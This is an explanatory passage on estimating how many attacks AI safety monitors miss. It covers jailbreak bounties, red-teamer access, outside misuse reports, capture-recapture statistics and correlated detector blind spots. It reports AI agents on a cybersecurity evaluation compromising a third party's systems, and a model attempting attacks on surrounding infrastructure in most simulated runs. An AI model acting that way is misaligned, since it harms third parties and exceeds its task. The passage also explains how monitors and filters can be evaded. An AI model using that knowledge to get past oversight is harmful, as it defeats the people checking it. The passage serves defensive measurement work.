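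The choice of questions also matters. In the first bounty, only four reports got a reasonably detailed answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. Many of the most successful reports also exploited the grading rules instead of defeating the classifiers. Automatic graders also make other mistakes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked an automatic judge against human annotators and found that only about 48% to 60% of its "vulnerable" verdicts were correct, depending on the prompts. A team that trained on such verdicts without checking them would label many failed attacks as successes.

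Even a bounty's figures can depend on a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were just using the free access. This threshold would also exclude an attacker who rarely set off the classifier. The test data in their earlier study had a similar problem. It included about 2,500 red-team prompts whose answers an output classifier had flagged as harmful, so it omitted prompts whose harmful answers the classifier missed.

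Tests of ChatGPT agent suggest that testers' access also affects what they find. OpenAI gave a pre-release version to 16 red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds, all of which OpenAI fixed. The institute could read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy text, which ordinary attackers cannot. It also began with an earlier version of the safeguards, so access may not fully explain its greater success.

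### Reports of misuse from outside

Red-teamers know they are taking part in a test. Real attackers have other goals, and people outside the AI company sometimes discover what they did.

OpenAI's repair team for ChatGPT agent takes reports from social media, a bug bounty and production traffic. For each report, the team checks that it can reproduce the attack and that OpenAI's systems really missed it. The second check is particularly useful for training because it confirms a miss, which ordinary review of flagged traffic cannot do. Production detections, however, still depend on some system noticing the attack. After its public test, Anthropic suggested a rapid response that would investigate users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. This also depends on detection, but it could catch an attacker with a new method if that person had failed many times before finding it.

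Investigations that start from a victim's network, rather than from suspicious prompts, can uncover misuse that looks unremarkable in the AI company's own traffic. *SesameOp* (Microsoft, 2025) reports that Microsoft's incident responders were investigating an intrusion in July 2025 when they found malware that misused an OpenAI service.

Engineers can also turn one incident into many tests. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to build new tests of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the simulated runs, while Astra never did. Although the incident involved misbehaving agents rather than a malicious user,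 a team could build examples from a reported attack in the same way.

Outside reports have their own selection bias. A victim is more likely to notice a break-in than a biology question that a model should not have answered. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against treating attack papers or companies' safety reports as an unbiased census, because a system may have more known failures simply because it is easier to test. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public reports of failures by AI agents, notes that the reports do not include how often people used each system without incident, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from them. If one product has ten reports and another has two, the first may only have more users.

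### Estimating what every channel missed

If two channels report attacks separately, the overlap between their reports can be used to roughly estimate how many attacks both missed. Ecologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a bounty finds 50 attacks, outside reports reveal 40, and 20 appear in both. The outside reports include 20 of the bounty's 50 attacks, or 40%. If they also include 40% of all attacks, their 40 must come from a total of 100. The formula is

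*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each channel and *m* is the number found by both. The two channels found 70 different attacks between them, so about 30 are still unknown.

For small numbers, statisticians often use Chapman's version, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives as

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1.

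The estimate here is 99. According to the same paper, software engineers have long used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors have checked a program.

The calculation assumes that the channels are independent and that every attack has the same chance of discovery. If there are another 100 attacks that neither channel can recognise, the true total is 200. The channels still find 50 and 40 attacks, with 20 found by both, so the estimate is still 100 and nothing in the data shows that it is wrong.

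A weaker shared blind spot also makes the estimated total number of attacks too low. At the invented service, the first tier catches 156 of the day's 200 attacks. Suppose outsiders report 20 attacks, 19 of kind A and one of kind B, and the filter had caught 18 of them. The estimated total is 156 × 20 ÷ 18, or 173, which puts the filter's recall at 90% instead of 78%. The estimate is wrong because the outsiders, like the filter, mostly noticed kind A. In effect, capture-recapture measures the filter's recall on the attacks that outsiders reported, so it is reliable only if those attacks are representative.

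Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from every register. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, simulated groups of 5,000 cases and three surveillance systems that each found some of them. In some scenarios, one system referred cases to another, or older patients were easier to detect. Each of the five estimation methods was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complex scenario, methods that allowed for links between the systems came within 20% to 30% of the true number of cases.

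Referrals could easily occur in monitoring. If bounty hunters post their findings online, the same attacks appear in the bounty and on social media, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A bounty that requires secrecy shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too high. A team may not know which effect is stronger. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, cites the view that neither of the method's two main assumptions can be tested directly.

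With a third channel, a team can estimate how strongly pairs of channels depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, although it found only one study that used three. The team still has to assume something about the attacks that all three channels missed.

A recent experiment with AI agents shows how well the method can work and how quietly it can fail. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, ran agents' recorded sessions again while parts of the logging system broke down. A separate complete record gave the true number of actions. Two activity logs and a record of the final state of the agents' environment produced a 95% interval that contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs on integrity grounds. Counting them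 as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.)

With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the truth in only 10 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had interrupted both logs at the same time, so they tended to lose the same actions. The record of the final state helped because it depended on what the agents had changed, not on the logging system. Similarly, a monitoring team might learn more from an investigation that starts with a victim's network than from a second monitor that reads the same text.

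In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that could not be inferred from the final state. The share of intervals containing the true value fell to 19%, but the intervals barely widened, so an engineer who saw only the estimates would have had no reason to distrust them.

The method also requires deciding whether two reports describe the same attack. Theodoro could match actions by exact identifiers, and the results were worse without them. Jailbreaks have no such identifiers. If a team recognised only 10 of the 20 matches in the first example, its estimate would double to 200.

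Another approach estimates how often kinds of failure not yet seen will occur. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this idea to AI testing. In a classical version, if 1,000 randomly sampled failures include five kinds that appear only once, about 5 in 1,000 future failures should be of a new kind. But the sample has to resemble real use. If it contained only failures that a filter had flagged, the estimate would apply only to future flagged failures.

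### Detectors that make different mistakes

A team can also reduce shared blind spots by using detectors that work differently. Snyk, a security company, compared its rule-based code scanner with language models in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 at a medium setting found every flaw in Snyk's reference set for 10 of 17 categories and none for four others. Snyk concludes that the two approaches complement each other. However, Snyk's scanner defined the reference set, so the comparison cannot show how much the scanner missed.

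Two detectors with the same design may still make different mistakes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that models trained in the same way were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Those models answered requests rather than judging them as monitors do, but the finding suggests that a second copy of a monitor, trained separately, might catch some attacks that the first one misses.

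The gain described earlier from combining Anthropic's probe with a less correlated classifier may be slightly overstated, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same test set they used to report the results. But equal weights did almost as well, so the benefit is probably real for attacks like those in the test.

The monitors' misses may overlap more on new kinds of attack. The probe and the classifiers learned from the same distribution of synthetic examples, so a kind of harm missing from the rules would be missing from the training data for all of them. Two monitors could each miss 5% of familiar attacks, with little overlap between their misses, and still both miss 90% of attacks of a new kind. If the test set contained no attacks of that kind, the measured correlation between the monitors' scores would be the same whether or not they shared this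 weakness.

How the detectors are arranged also matters. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacks, independently. If an alarm from either is enough, the pair misses 4%. If the second checks only what the first escalates, the pair misses 36%, because an attack only has to get past one of them. In a study of monitors that need little compute, Cunningham and colleagues found that two tiers sometimes did slightly better than the strongest monitor alone, because the first tier removed some of the second tier's false alarms. They warn that this gain on a fixed test set may disappear if attackers can find prompts that the first tier reliably misses.

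A more informative test would leave every example of one kind of attack out of both detectors' training data, as Kisielewicz and colleagues did for web filters, and count how often both detectors miss that kind. Repeating this for several kinds would show whether the detectors fail together on unfamiliar attacks. The test would still cover only kinds of attack that the team already knew well enough to leave out.
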